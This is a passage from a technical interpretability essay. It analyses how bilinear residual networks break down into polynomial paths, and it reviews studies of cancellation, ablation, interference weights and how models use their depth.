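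The Gaussian metric adds the missing part using Isserlis' theorem. By this theorem, the average of a product of independent standard normal variables is the number of ways to pair up the factors so that each pair contains the same variable twice. The eight factors of x⁸ can be paired in 105 ways, so its average is 105.

We can find the expected square of 0.05x⁴ by pairing the leaves of two copies of its tree, each with four leaves. Of the 105 pairings, 24 join every leaf of one copy to a leaf of the other, 72 have one pair inside each copy, and 9 have two pairs inside each copy. Multiplying these counts by 0.05² gives the path's contributions from Hermite orders 4, 2 and 0, which are 0.06, 0.18 and 0.0225. Pairing two leaves of the same tree corresponds to taking a trace over two of the tensor's inputs, so the traces determine how much of a path falls into lower orders.

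For deeper networks, the three-step recursion covers only part of this sum. Two layers that each square their input, with all weights equal to 1, compute x⁴. The recursion gives 2 after one layer and 8 after two, but the average of x⁸ over Gaussian inputs is 105, because the recursion counts only the 8 pairings that match the two trees branch by branch. Its result is a valid way to compare weights, but calculating the exact average requires counting all the pairings.

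### What single paths would require

The recursion assumes that both inputs of every layer come from the same previous layer, so one G per layer is enough. In a path such as B₂(x, B₁(x, x)), one input of B₂ is x itself and the other is the output of B₁. Comparing two paths would therefore require a separate matrix for each pair of subtrees that can occur in the calculation.

Paths of different degrees also have no ordinary inner product, because their tensors have different numbers of inputs. Padding the smaller tensor with constant 1s makes the calculation possible, but it treats x² and x⁴ as unrelated, although they are highly correlated on Gaussian inputs. Only pairings of leaves within the same tree can capture that overlap. Comparing a degree-8 path with itself involves 16 leaves and about 2 million pairings. A program could merge many of these by symmetry, but the number still grows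 rapidly with degree.

There are also many paths to compare. The 26,795 merged trees of a five-layer network form about 359 million pairs. Its 32 degree parts form only 528 pairs, so they are a more practical starting point.

We can estimate a table like the one above without most of the algebra by running the degree recursion from the previous section on many random inputs and averaging the products of the parts. The same code works with real data, but high degrees require many samples because a few extreme inputs dominate the average. For the quartic path of the scalar network, estimating the expected square with a standard error of 1% takes about 1.8 million samples.

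### Cancellation and what the function determines

Two paths can each have a large output but nearly cancel when added. If the two layers of a scalar network have weights 0.5 and −0.4, their quadratic paths output 0.5x² and −0.4x², with expected squares of 0.75 and 0.48. The sum, 0.1x², has an expected square of 0.03.

Trained networks contain cancellation of this kind. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) examines erasure in a four-layer language model, where one component writes to the residual stream, later components use that output, and another component then removes it by writing its negative. The paper tracks this by measuring how much of each component's output remains in the stream after every layer. An erased output can still have a large effect because other components read it before it was removed, just as two quadratic trees that cancel can still leave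 a cubic part.

Cancellation also limits what a path's size can say about the function. Suppose layer 1 adds αx₁² to the second coordinate, and layer 2 reads only the first coordinate and adds βx₁² to the second. The output is

(x₁, x₂ + (α + β)x₁²).

The function determines only the sum α + β. With α = 1,000 and β = −999.9, the two paths are very large, but the network computes the same function as with α = 0.1 and β = 0. Every measure of the individual paths differs between these two cases, even though the total degree-2 part is the same.

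Dahlgren and colleagues give a version of this example for squared layers. There the output depends on α² + β², so the possible weights lie on a circle and cannot grow without limit. They proved that the function almost always determines the weights, but they also found other exceptions. In one, a row of weights can move from one layer to the other without changing the output. In another, a two-layer network with one zero matrix computes the same function after the layers swap places. The exceptions have not been fully classified, but in all of them some hidden unit drops out of the highest-degree part. In squared networks without such units, the function also determines the division among paths.

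Even so, that division may be hard to recover in practice. As shown earlier, exchanging the scalar network's two layers swaps their quadratic paths but changes only the quartic coefficient. On Gaussian inputs, the expected squared difference between the original and swapped functions is 0.0945, or 1.7% of the total. Unless one reads the weights directly, a claim about which quadratic path matters more rests on this small difference at degree 4.

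### What happens when a path is removed

The loss from removing a path depends on what replaces it. Suppose we want to reproduce the scalar network's own output on Gaussian inputs, and we measure loss as squared error. Replacing the quartic path with zero gives a loss of 0.2625, and replacing it with its average, 0.15, gives 0.24. If the other terms can adjust by adding 0.3x² − 0.15, the loss falls to 0.06.

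*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a component with the constant that minimises the loss, so that the measured importance does not include damage from a badly chosen replacement. In the example, that constant is the average. The paper reports that circuits (small sets of components sufficient for a task) found with this method were smaller and had lower loss than those found with earlier kinds of ablation.

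The order of removal matters too. Replacing the quartic path with zero increases the error by 0.2625 if that path is removed first. If the quadratic path has already been removed, the increase is 1.3125, five times as much, because the two paths' outputs have the same sign and the errors from removing them reinforce each other.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each path's contribution over all possible orders. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) describes how to use it to divide a function's variance among its inputs. Applied to the paths here, it splits each product equally between its two terms and gives the row sums of the earlier table. The shares are 28.7%, 35.7%, 21.5% and 14.1%, which add up to 100%.

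That total doesn't show how much of each share comes from overlap, which makes up two thirds of the quartic path's 14.1%. In the cancelling example with 0.5x² and −0.4x², the division gives 0.15 to one path and −0.12 to the other. The 2026 paper raises the related objection that an input the function never uses can receive a positive share if it is correlated with one the function uses.

Removing a whole layer can also give misleading results, because it deletes every path through that layer, and those paths can cancel each other. At x = −2, the scalar network outputs 0 with both layers, 0 with only layer 1, −1.2 with only layer 2 and −2 with neither. Removing layer 2 therefore changes nothing when layer 1 is present, but lowers the output by 0.8 when layer 1 has already been removed. In the complete network, the cubic and quartic paths together exactly cancel layer 2's quadratic path, so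 a test on this input would wrongly suggest that layer 2 does nothing.

Researchers see similar behaviour in ordinary language models and call it self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes this in a circuit that picks the right name to complete a sentence. When researchers remove the heads that copy the name, a backup head takes over and heads that oppose the answer weaken. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that information about single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Its method removes the main components first and then ranks the rest by how much their ablation effects grow. On the name task, this recovered the known backup heads.

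### Large contributions that do no useful work

A path can change the output a great deal without improving it. Let y be the correct answer, f the network's output and g the output of one path. Removing g changes the expected squared error by

E[g²] + 2E[g(y − f)],

where E denotes the average over inputs. The first part is the path's size. The second depends on whether the path pushes the output towards the correct answer, and it can make the total negative.

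The scalar network shows how harmful paths can survive training. Suppose the correct function is x + 0.7x² + 0.2x³, with no quartic term. Matching the quadratic and cubic terms requires layer weights of 0.5 and 0.2, in either order, which makes the quartic coefficient 0.05 or 0.02. If it is 0.05, the quartic path contributes only error, and removing it would reduce the loss by 0.2625, to zero. Training can reduce this error by introducing errors in the other terms, but it can't remove the quartic path alone.

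In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at the AI company Anthropic found a comparable effect in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They expanded it into about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, MLP features and output scores. Each connection is a product of the model's matrices, so the connections share parameters much as paths do. Turner and colleagues call irrelevant or harmful connections "interference weights".

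Each connection was given two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much removing the connection would change the output probabilities, and helpfulness is the resulting rise in loss. Neither score measures the connection's size. For example, a pattern of connections that raised every logit equally would have no effect, however large it was, because softmax depends only on differences between logits.

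Their main example concerns the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model must predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct-path weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths usually outweigh this weight, so its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". Whenever it affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. A bilinear network with skip connections has the same kind of direct path from input tokens to output scores, so the example applies there too.

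Large weights were sometimes helpful and sometimes misleading. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text pointed to sensible tokens and were helpful. But the largest weights of a feature for French and similar languages pointed to Arabic script and were ineffective or harmful. In another feature, two paths that carried information about position almost exactly cancelled each other. A line fitted to one contribution against the other had a slope of −0.993.

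Effectiveness was a better guide than size to which connections mattered, though an imperfect one. Among 1,111 sampled connections, the most effective were all helpful, but moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of all connections raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, compared with a total loss of about 3.4 nats. Removing the same number of the smallest connections raised it much more.

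The number of connections that carry "most" of the function depended heavily on the threshold. Turner and colleagues estimated from a sample of 7,765 connections that 2.43% of connections, or about 8 million in the whole model, account for 90% of the total helpfulness of the helpful ones. Reaching 99% takes 13.6%, or about 45 million. These estimates add up the effects of removing connections one at a time, and Turner and colleagues expect that removing many together would have a different effect from that sum.

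## Which paths carry most of the function in trained networks?

Low-degree terms probably account for most of the function in the closest case studied, but the evidence is indirect. None of the works cited here measures how much each degree contributes in a trained deep bilinear network with skip connections. A related family of polynomial models depends heavily on high degrees, and most studies of ordinary residual networks concern the number of layers in a path, not its degree.

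### A χ-net whose first layers are nearly linear

Dooms and colleagues trained their main χ-net on Street View House Numbers, a dataset of photographed digits. They converted the pictures to greyscale and added noise. A linear map turns each picture into 256 numbers, three bilinear layers with an appended 1 process them, and a last linear map scores the ten digits. During training the network also divides its activations by a typical size. After training, this scaling is one fixed number per layer, which Dooms and colleagues multiplied into the weights. Each score is therefore a polynomial of degree at most 8 in the pixels.

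They then rotated the dimensions between layers so that the ones with the most weight in the whole network came first. In the first two bilinear layers, interactions with the constant 1 made up about 90% of the norm of the interaction matrices. Multiplying a feature by 1 leaves it unchanged, so these layers mostly add features together. The third layer is denser and multiplies many pairs of features.

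The effective number of dimensions entering each layer shows the same pattern. It is 2.1 for the first layer, 3.3 for the second and 13.3 for the third. A value below 2 would mean that only the constant matters and the model is fully linear. Analysing each layer separately gives 83, 166 and 100, which hides this structure.

If the first two layers were exactly linear, apart from constants, the third would multiply linear functions of the pixels and the whole network would be quadratic. To interpret the model, Dooms and colleagues treated the first two layers as linear and traced the last layer's most important eigenvector for each digit back to the pixels. The resulting images look like typical digits.

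The accuracies of separately trained models also suggest that quadratic terms are enough for most of the task.

| Bilinear layers | 0 (linear model) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible degree | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| χ-net accuracy | 23% | 83.8% | 84.2% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| ReLU network of the same depth | – | 85.7% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 88.0% |

Going from degree 1 to degree 2 adds about 61 percentage points, and going from degree 2 to degree 16 adds another 2.7. The first jump is probably large because house numbers can be lighter or darker than their background. Reversing the contrast flips the sign of a linear feature but leaves its square unchanged.

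Together, the weights and the accuracies suggest that low-degree terms, mostly quadratic ones, contribute most of the three-layer model's output. This is an inference, because Dooms and colleagues did not separate the output by degree.

The 90% figure is weaker support than it seems. Suppose each of the first two layers computes h + ch² for a single number h, and the third layer squares its input. The interaction matrix of the first two layers has rows (0, ½) and (½, c), and the constant's entries hold 90% of its squared norm when c is about 0.24. Multiplying out all three layers gives

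x² + 0.94x³ + 0.44x⁴ + 0.13x⁵ + …

The quadratic term supplies 62% of the output at x = 0.5 but only 39% at x = 1. Small departures from linearity add up because the third layer multiplies each one by all the other terms. In a wide network, the higher terms may not reinforce each other as they do here, so the quadratic terms' share could be much larger. That share depends on the size of the features relative to the constant, which the weights alone don't determine.

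The task is also a poor test of whether high-degree terms matter. ReLU networks gained only 2.3 points from three extra layers, so depth could add little in either architecture. And the χ-net has a constant input instead of skip connections, so it may learn to rely on different polynomial terms than a residual network would.

### A model that relies on high degrees

Good accuracy from a separately trained quadratic model shows that a quadratic function can do the task, but not that a deeper model does it with its own quadratic terms. Convy and Whaley (2022), in *Interaction decompositions for tensor network regression*, found a large gap in accuracy between separately trained quadratic models and the quadratic terms within a higher-degree model.

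Convy and Whaley's models classify images of 8 × 8 pixels. Each pixel enters as a pair (1, x), and the model computes a weighted sum of all products that take either the 1 or the x from each pair. There are 2⁶⁴ such products, with degrees from 0 to 64, and no pixel appears more than once in a product. There are too many weights to store, so the model builds them from a network of small tensors arranged in a ring or a binary tree. Convy and Whaley separated each model's output by degree, using the same rule as the degree recursion described earlier.

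The experiments used ten models of each kind trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ten trained on Fashion MNIST, a harder set of clothing pictures. The first experiment measured the accuracy of normally trained models using only their parts up to a given degree. The second used new models that contained only those degrees from the start of training.

| Average accuracy | MNIST, ring | MNIST, tree | Fashion MNIST, ring | Fashion MNIST, tree |
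|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model, all degrees | 98.3% | 98.5% | 82.7% | 83.4% |
| Normal model, only degrees up to 2 | 46% | 42% | 25% | 21% |
| Normal model, only degrees up to 4 | 71% | 61% | 25% | 21% |
| Normal model, only degrees up to 10 | 88% | 74% | 28% | 24% |
| New model trained with degrees up to 2 | 96.2% | 96.4% | 79.6% | 80.1% |
| New model trained with degrees up to 4 | 98.0% | 98.4% | 82.1% | 82.8% |
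| New model trained with degrees up to 10 | 98.3% | 98.5% | 82.6% | 83.3% |

The normal models' accuracy levelled off at a maximum degree between 31 and 54, depending on the dataset and the arrangement. The tasks did not require such high degrees, since a tree model trained with degrees up to 8 scored slightly higher on MNIST than the normal tree model while using about a billionth as many products.

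Part of the normal models' dependence on high degrees comes from cancellation. On Fashion MNIST, the largest single-degree parts had average sizes between 100 and 10,000, although the final scores had to lie roughly between 0 and 1. Cutting the sum off at degree 10 removes the higher-degree parts that cancel large lower-degree ones. The low accuracy therefore shows that the low-degree parts are unusable without the rest, though they may still contain substantial information.

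Convy and Whaley suggest that, because the tensors are shared, avoiding harmful high-degree weights may require poor low-degree ones. The harmful quartic path in the previous section also came from shared weights.

A bilinear network with skip connections may behave differently from Convy and Whaley's models, in which most products have degrees near 32 and nothing in the architecture favours the lower ones. A residual network whose layers have small weights starts close to the direct path, and each further application of a layer makes a term smaller. The choice of zero for the inputs also affects how the function is divided among degrees. Convy and Whaley scaled the pixels from −0.5 to 0.5, so a black pixel multiplies every product that contains it by −0.5. Measuring brightness from 0 to 1 would change the division but not the function. For example, x₁x₂ has only a degree-2 part, but with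 y = x + 0.5 it becomes y₁y₂ − 0.5y₁ − 0.5y₂ + 0.25.

Even so, this result limits what we can conclude from the χ-net accuracies. Settling the question would require running the degree recursion on the trained χ-net and measuring its accuracy using only the parts up to each degree.

### What skip connections add

Chen, Pan and Dong (2021), in *Residual Tensor Train*, tested what happens when such a model gains skip connections. A plain tensor train multiplies the features of one pixel after another into a running result, so each of its terms contains features from every pixel. The residual version also adds the previous running result and a linear function of the new pixel at each step:

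yₙ = Wₙ(yₙ₋₁, xₙ) + yₙ₋₁ + Vₙxₙ.

With three inputs, this produces each input alone, each pair and the product of all three. On artificial data with linear, pairwise and three-way terms, the residual version had lower error than the plain one, which did better than linear regression.

On 14 × 14 pixel images, residual connections improved the accuracy of the larger models only slightly. Averaged over ten runs, accuracy rose from 98.70% to 98.96% on MNIST and from 88.79% to 89.85% on Fashion MNIST, with about 1% more parameters. The gain was larger when training data was scarce, rising to 3.9 percentage points with 600 MNIST images (from 85.9% to 89.8%).

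These gains may not come from low-order terms. The smaller plain model often failed to train at all and averaged 38.5% on the full MNIST training set, while the residual model of about the same size reached 98.5%, so part of the benefit is stability. The plain model could already produce something like lower-order terms, because Chen, Pan and Dong encoded each pixel as a cosine and a sine. The cosine is 1 for a black pixel, which acts like a constant input. The comparison is between whole models, so it doesn't show which orders the residual model relies on after training.

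### Low orders come first in training

In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) study a polynomial transformer that is closer to a bilinear residual network. Its attention layers mix tokens with learned weights that do not depend on the text, so each layer is linear. Between layers, the model squares every entry (a special case of a bilinear layer) and adds a skip connection.

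The model predicts a hidden token from the others. With n attention layers, it has n − 1 squarings, so it can combine up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ copies of the other tokens. Rende and colleagues also count the hidden token, which gives interactions of order up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1.

Models were first trained on artificial sequences in which tokens interacted only in groups of four. A one-layer model could do no better than the best model that uses only pairwise interactions, and a two-layer model could do no better than the best model limited to interactions among three tokens. A three-layer model matched the true four-way interactions. During training, its loss levelled off at the value for pairs, then at the value for triples, and then fell to its final level. The third layer's weights changed first, then the second layer's, then the first layer's.

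The expansion into paths helps explain this order. A path's coefficient is a product of layer weights, so when all weights are small, changing one has little effect on a term that contains several others. In the scalar network with layer weights a and b, the quadratic, cubic and quartic coefficients are a + b, 2ab and a²b. If both weights are 0.1, a small change in a affects the quadratic coefficient five times as much as the cubic one and fifty times as much as the quartic one. Rende and colleagues derived a similar result for a two-layer version of their model. If both layers start at zero, the last layer can learn through the skip connection, but the first receives no gradient.

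They then trained versions with two, four and six layers on the TinyStories dataset, which allowed interactions of order up to 3, 9 and 33. The final loss fell with each increase in depth. Higher-order terms may help with real text, but the deeper models also had more parameters, and 33 is only the highest order available to the six-layer model.

Rende and colleagues sampled text from the three trained models to produce imitations of the dataset with interactions of limited order. They then tested an ordinary four-layer transformer on these imitations at different points in its training on the real stories. Its loss on the order-3 text barely changed after 10,000 steps, and its loss on the order-9 text levelled off after about 30,000. Its loss on the order-33 text was still falling when training ended at about 100,000 steps. A two-layer GPT-style model showed the same sequence. Stopping training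 early would thus give a model that relies more on low orders, but the experiments don't measure how much each order contributes to the fully trained model.

### Short paths in image networks

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) began research on path length with *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. They described an image network with n residual modules as a collection of 2ⁿ paths. Most of their experiments used a 110-layer network with 54 modules, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

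Deleting almost any single module from the trained residual network had no noticeable effect on its accuracy. In VGG, an older design without skip connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. Deleting more modules from the residual network, or shuffling their order, raised the error gradually. Veit and colleagues compared the residual network to an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, because an ensemble also gets worse gradually as models are removed.

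They then measured how much gradient, the signal training uses to adjust the weights, reached the input along paths of different lengths. More than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 modules, but the gradient along a path shrank roughly exponentially with its length. Multiplying the number of paths of each length by their average gradient showed that nearly all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 modules, which make up 0.45% of all paths. To check this, they trained a new network using a random 23 of its 54 modules at each step, so the typical path went through about 11 or 12. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network. The difference was not statistically significant.

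*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) reached a similar conclusion using shallower networks. A 14-layer network with ten parallel branches in each module had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.37% for a 110-layer network with the same number of parameters. An eight-layer network with 23 branches had a higher error of 7.37%. In a bilinear network, parallel branches are equivalent to one layer with more hidden units, so replacing depth with branches would greatly reduce the highest possible degree.

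### Why a short path can have a high degree

Path length and degree are related, but neither determines the other. In a bilinear network without biases, a tree whose longest branch goes through k layers has at least k + 1 leaves, if each layer adds one fresh copy of the input, and at most 2ᵏ, if every branch splits at every layer. Low-degree paths are therefore always short, but short paths can have a high degree. Paths of 5 to 17 layers, for example, could have any degree from 6 to 131,072.

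With biases, a layer can multiply a feature by a constant, which makes the path longer without raising its degree. The first two layers of the χ-net mostly do this, and many of the network's important paths seem to have degree 1 or 2. This is evidence for the importance of low-degree paths but not of short ones, because every path in the χ-net goes through all three bilinear layers.

The gradient measurement of Veit and colleagues also counts length differently from the expansion into trees. They ran the whole network forwards, and restricted only the backward calculation to the chosen path. In the scalar network at x = 2, the derivative of the output is

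(1 + 0.4h₁)(1 + x) = (1 + 1.6)(1 + 2) = 7.8.

A gradient path that bypasses a layer can still depend on what that layer computed. For example, the gradient path through layer 2 alone contributes 0.4h₁ = 1.6, but h₁ = x + 0.5x² already contains the output of layer 1, so half of that 1.6 comes from the cubic term B₂(x, B₁(x, x)), which uses both layers. Veit and colleagues showed that training can succeed with mostly short gradient paths, but this does not establish that long or high-degree terms are negligible in the trained function.

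The expansion by Dherin and Munn avoids this problem because it evaluates every block function and derivative at the network's input. In a ReLU network, its terms have no polynomial degree, but they can still be sorted by the number of blocks they use.

### How language models use their depth

Several studies since 2025 suggest that many layers of language models make little use of one another's outputs. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran arithmetic problems through Llama 3.1 70B, skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the output of each later layer changed. The later outputs changed considerably when the skipped layer was in the first half of the network but little when it was in the second half, even though the effect on the prediction was about the same. The late layers thus seem to contribute separately. In a bilinear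 network, this would mean that few large terms combine one late layer with another.

Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models use more layers for harder problems, either on competition mathematics or on questions that require several facts. They also fitted linear maps from the layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to those of a 14-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the larger model appears to spread similar computations over more layers. But small models that they trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps, so how models use depth may depend on the training data.

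*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports the same under-use in Qwen models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained for reasoning. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) also finds it in 26 models of protein sequences and structures, where a subset of layers does much of the useful computation and the other layers mainly refine the result.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, propose that most layers work like an ensemble, each making a similar correction with its own errors, which partly average out. In Pythia, a family of open models, the changes that middle layers made to the residual stream shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the network's depth. Using about 200 published training results, they estimated that the part of the loss due to limited depth falls as depth to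 the power −1.2 ± 0.3. Averaging independent errors would give a power of about −1. Successive layers' changes pointed in mostly unrelated directions, which counts against the alternative explanation that layers take small steps along a smooth path, each building on the last.

Small updates alone would not show that combinations of layers are unimportant. Suppose a scalar network has L layers and each computes h + (c/L)h², so that every update shrinks in proportion to 1/L. The cubic part consists of L(L − 1) ordered trees, each with a coefficient of c²/L², for a total of c²(1 − 1/L). As the network gets deeper, this approaches c² instead of zero. The whole function approaches

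x/(1 − cx) = x + cx² + c²x³ + …

With c = 0.5 and x = 1, the terms above degree 2 make up a quarter of the output, no matter how small each layer's update becomes. These terms would matter less in Liu and colleagues' ensemble, because its layers do not build on each other's changes.

Similarity between layers can be misleading too. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, define an index that equals the number of layers if the stream is completely different after each one, and 1 if it never changes. For models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers, the index was between 1.15 and 2.30. But each layer adds to the stream, so neighbouring states resemble each other even if all the additions are unrelated. In that case the index for L layers is 2L/(L + 1), which is always less than 2. Fifteen of the sixteen models scored below that value,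 mainly because their layers' updates resemble each other. Gahtan and colleagues therefore warn against reading a low index as evidence that a model wastes its layers.

### What layers compute only together

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured combinations of layers directly and found that they matter. They applied the grouping by layer described earlier to sets of neighbouring layers, using runs with different layers switched off to isolate the part of the output that requires the whole set. In a bilinear network, this part is the sum of all paths that use every layer in the set. For a set of k layers without biases, these paths have degrees from k + 1 to 2ᵏ in the stream that enters the set.

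Kim and Lim divide the size of this joint part by the size of the last layer's update. In the two-layer scalar network at x = 2, the joint part is 2.4 and the update is 3.2, so the ratio is 0.75. The table gives typical ratios for two of their seven models, at the earliest checkpoint and the last one they used.

| Layers in the set | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, earliest | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
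| Pythia-6.9B, last | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.40 |
| Amber-7B, earliest | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Amber-7B, last | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

Before or early in training, the joint part shrinks by roughly half with each additional layer, as expected if long paths were negligible. By the last checkpoint, this decline has mostly disappeared. The ratio rose in all seven models and for every set size.

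The joint part can partly cancel the other parts, so these ratios can exceed 1 and are not shares of the function. For six layers, the calculation combines 64 runs, most of them with layers missing. In an ordinary transformer, the remaining layers in those runs receive inputs unlike any in training, which could inflate the result.

Kim and Lim also subtracted the joint part from the stream of the intact model. In all 35 combinations of model and set size, this raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, more than subtracting a random vector of the same size did. In the largest models the difference was more than a hundredfold. However, a random vector is a weak baseline, because most of it may point in directions that later layers hardly use. Subtracting an equally large part that needs fewer layers would better test whether long combinations matter more than short ones.

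The results conflict less with those of Csordás and colleagues than they first appear to. In Pythia-410M, the joint computation became concentrated in a band of early layers, and Csordás and colleagues found that layers work separately mainly in the second half of a network.

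## How can paths be dropped, and how large is the error?

If a few paths produced most of a network's output, one could drop the others and explain only those few. One can drop paths by degree, by the number of layers they use, or one tree at a time. One can also keep every tree but reduce the number of dimensions the layers use to pass information to each other.

The table applies some of these rules to the three-layer scalar network from earlier, with layer weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The network has 20 merged trees and outputs 12.384 at x = 2.

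| Rule | Trees kept | Output at x = 2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep degrees up to 4 | 12 | 10.144 | 18% |
| Keep trees that use at most two different layers | 10 | 9.184 | 26% |
| Keep trees whose longest branch goes through at most two layers | 11 | 9.504 | 23% |
| Remove only 4B₃(x, B₂(x, B₁(x, x))) | 19 | 11.744 | 5% |

A tree's "number of layers" can mean the total number it uses or the largest number on any one branch. The tree 2B₃(B₁(x, x), B₂(x, x)) uses three layers, but no branch goes through more than two of them, so the second rule drops it and the third keeps it.

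The rules also differ in how much computation they need. The degree recursion can stop at degree 4, but counting different layers requires running the network with some layers switched off. The three runs with two layers on give 7.2, 5.6 and 3.584, the three with one layer on give 4, 2.8 and 2.4, and the run with none on gives 2. The sum of the first three, minus the sum of the next three, plus 2, is 9.184. A 50-layer network would need 1,276 runs.

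A version of the repeated-run procedure for attention heads can limit the longest branch to two layers with two runs, whatever the network's depth. In the first run, every layer receives only x, and the outputs are 2, 0.8 and 0.4. In the second run, each layer receives x plus the first-run outputs of the layers before it. The outputs are now 2, 3.2 and 2.304, and their sum plus x is 9.504.

### A worst-case bound

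A bound on the dropped terms needs one number per layer, which limits how large the layer's output can be. Suppose that for every layer and all vectors u and v,

‖B(u, v)‖ ≤ β‖u‖‖v‖.

A tree of degree d applies B d − 1 times to d copies of x, so its length is at most βᵈ⁻¹‖x‖ᵈ. Writing ρ = β‖x‖ turns this into ρᵈ⁻¹‖x‖. If there are c_d ordered trees of degree d, the degree-d part is at most

c_d ρᵈ⁻¹ ‖x‖.

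The number ρ is the size of the largest output a layer could produce from x, divided by the size of x. At ρ = 0.1, a layer that receives x can change it by at most 10%. For three layers, the tree counts for degrees 1 through 8 are 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 8, 4 and 1, and the bound divides among the degrees as follows.

| ρ | Share of the bound above degree 2 | Share above degree 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06% | under 0.0001% |
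| 0.1 | 5% | 0.08% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 16% |
| 1 | 90% | 55% |

For deeper networks, it helps that N layers never have more than Nᵈ⁻¹ ordered trees of degree d. If Nρ is below 1, everything above degree K therefore adds up to at most

(Nρ)ᴷ‖x‖ / (1 − Nρ).

With 100 layers and ρ = 0.001, the terms above degree 2 total at most 1.1% of the length of x. If Nρ is 1 or more, this formula gives no bound, but summing the finite list of tree counts still does.

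The error bound can be much too large if β is estimated crudely. The product of the spectral norms of D, L and R is an easy upper limit on β, where the spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For the earlier example layer, x₁² + 6x₁x₂ − 2x₂², this product is 18.9, while the true β is 3.85, the largest absolute eigenvalue. The bound on a degree-4 part includes β as a factor three times, so using the easy limit would make that bound about 118 times larger.

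The bound also assumes that every tree has its largest possible size and that all trees point in the same direction. A scalar network with positive weights reaches the bound for any positive input if each layer has its own β. At x = −2, the two-layer scalar network outputs zero, while the bound is 7.2.

### The error on actual inputs

The two-layer scalar network, x + 0.7x² + 0.2x³ + 0.05x⁴, shows how quickly a harmless cut can become a bad one.

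| x | Full output | Error from dropping degree 4 | Error from dropping degrees 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.107 | 0.005% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1.95 | 2.6% | 13% |
| 3 | 18.75 | 22% | 50% |
| 10 | 780 | 64% | 90% |

Higher-degree terms grow faster with the input, so dropping paths can work on typical inputs but fail on large ones. Cancellation between terms can also make the relative error large, even when the input is not. At x = −2, the full output is zero but dropping the quartic term gives −0.8, so the relative error is unbounded near that input.

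The average error over random inputs can hide large errors on rare ones. On standard normal inputs, the expected squared error from dropping the quartic term is 4.7% of the expected squared output. About 44% of that error comes from inputs above 3 or below −3, which make up 0.27% of the distribution. A test on 100 random inputs has a 76% chance of including none of them.

When x has hundreds of independent entries, its length varies much less. But an input of ordinary length can still line up unusually well with a direction that a layer amplifies.

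The error for any particular input is easy to check because the dropped part is the full output minus the kept terms. In a bilinear network, the dropped part is a sum of known trees. Chen and colleagues cannot expand their remainder this way for ordinary residual networks, but they can adjust the weights in their averages to minimize it for a given input.

### Why one tree cannot be deleted from the weights

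A layer uses the same weights in every tree that goes through it. In the two-layer scalar network with weights a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the quartic coefficient is a²b, so removing the quartic term requires setting a or b to zero. Setting a to zero leaves x + 0.2x², and setting b to zero leaves x + 0.5x². No choice of weights removes the quartic term but keeps the cubic term, because the cubic term needs both a and b to be nonzero.

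To prune the tree, one has to compute it separately and subtract it:

h₂ − B₂(B₁(x, x), B₁(x, x)).

At x = 2 this gives 7.2 − 0.8 = 6.4. The ordinary run already computes B₁(x, x), so the only extra computation is one more application of B₂.

In a deeper network, the result depends on where the subtraction is made. Subtracting 0.8 from the final output of the three-layer network removes one tree and gives 11.584. Subtracting it right after layer 2 reduces the input to layer 3 from 7.2 to 6.4 and gives a final output of 10.496. This output is 1.088 lower because subtracting earlier also removes all the larger trees that contain the pruned tree as a branch.

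A wider network can also avoid computing the tree at all. If the stream keeps x and B₁(x, x) in separate coordinates, the second layer can multiply x by itself and by B₁(x, x) without multiplying B₁(x, x) by itself. This doubles the width for two layers. Keeping K degrees separate throughout a network requires K copies of the stream.

Pruning is less clear-cut in ordinary transformers than in bilinear networks. *The residual expansion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presented a transformer as a sum of nonlinear paths. Joseph Miller objected that nonlinear layers do not distribute over sums, and the post's author agreed that the expansion was wrong. One can still draw the transformer as overlapping paths, but removing one may change what another computes. In a bilinear network, subtracting a tree from the final output leaves every other tree unchanged.

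Deleting a whole layer is simpler than pruning a tree, but it removes many paths at once. Veit and colleagues deleted 10 of the 54 modules in their image network. This left one path in 1,024 (the paper's figure of roughly one in a million is a mistake), and the error rose to about 20%. The share of paths that survive is therefore a poor predictor of the error.

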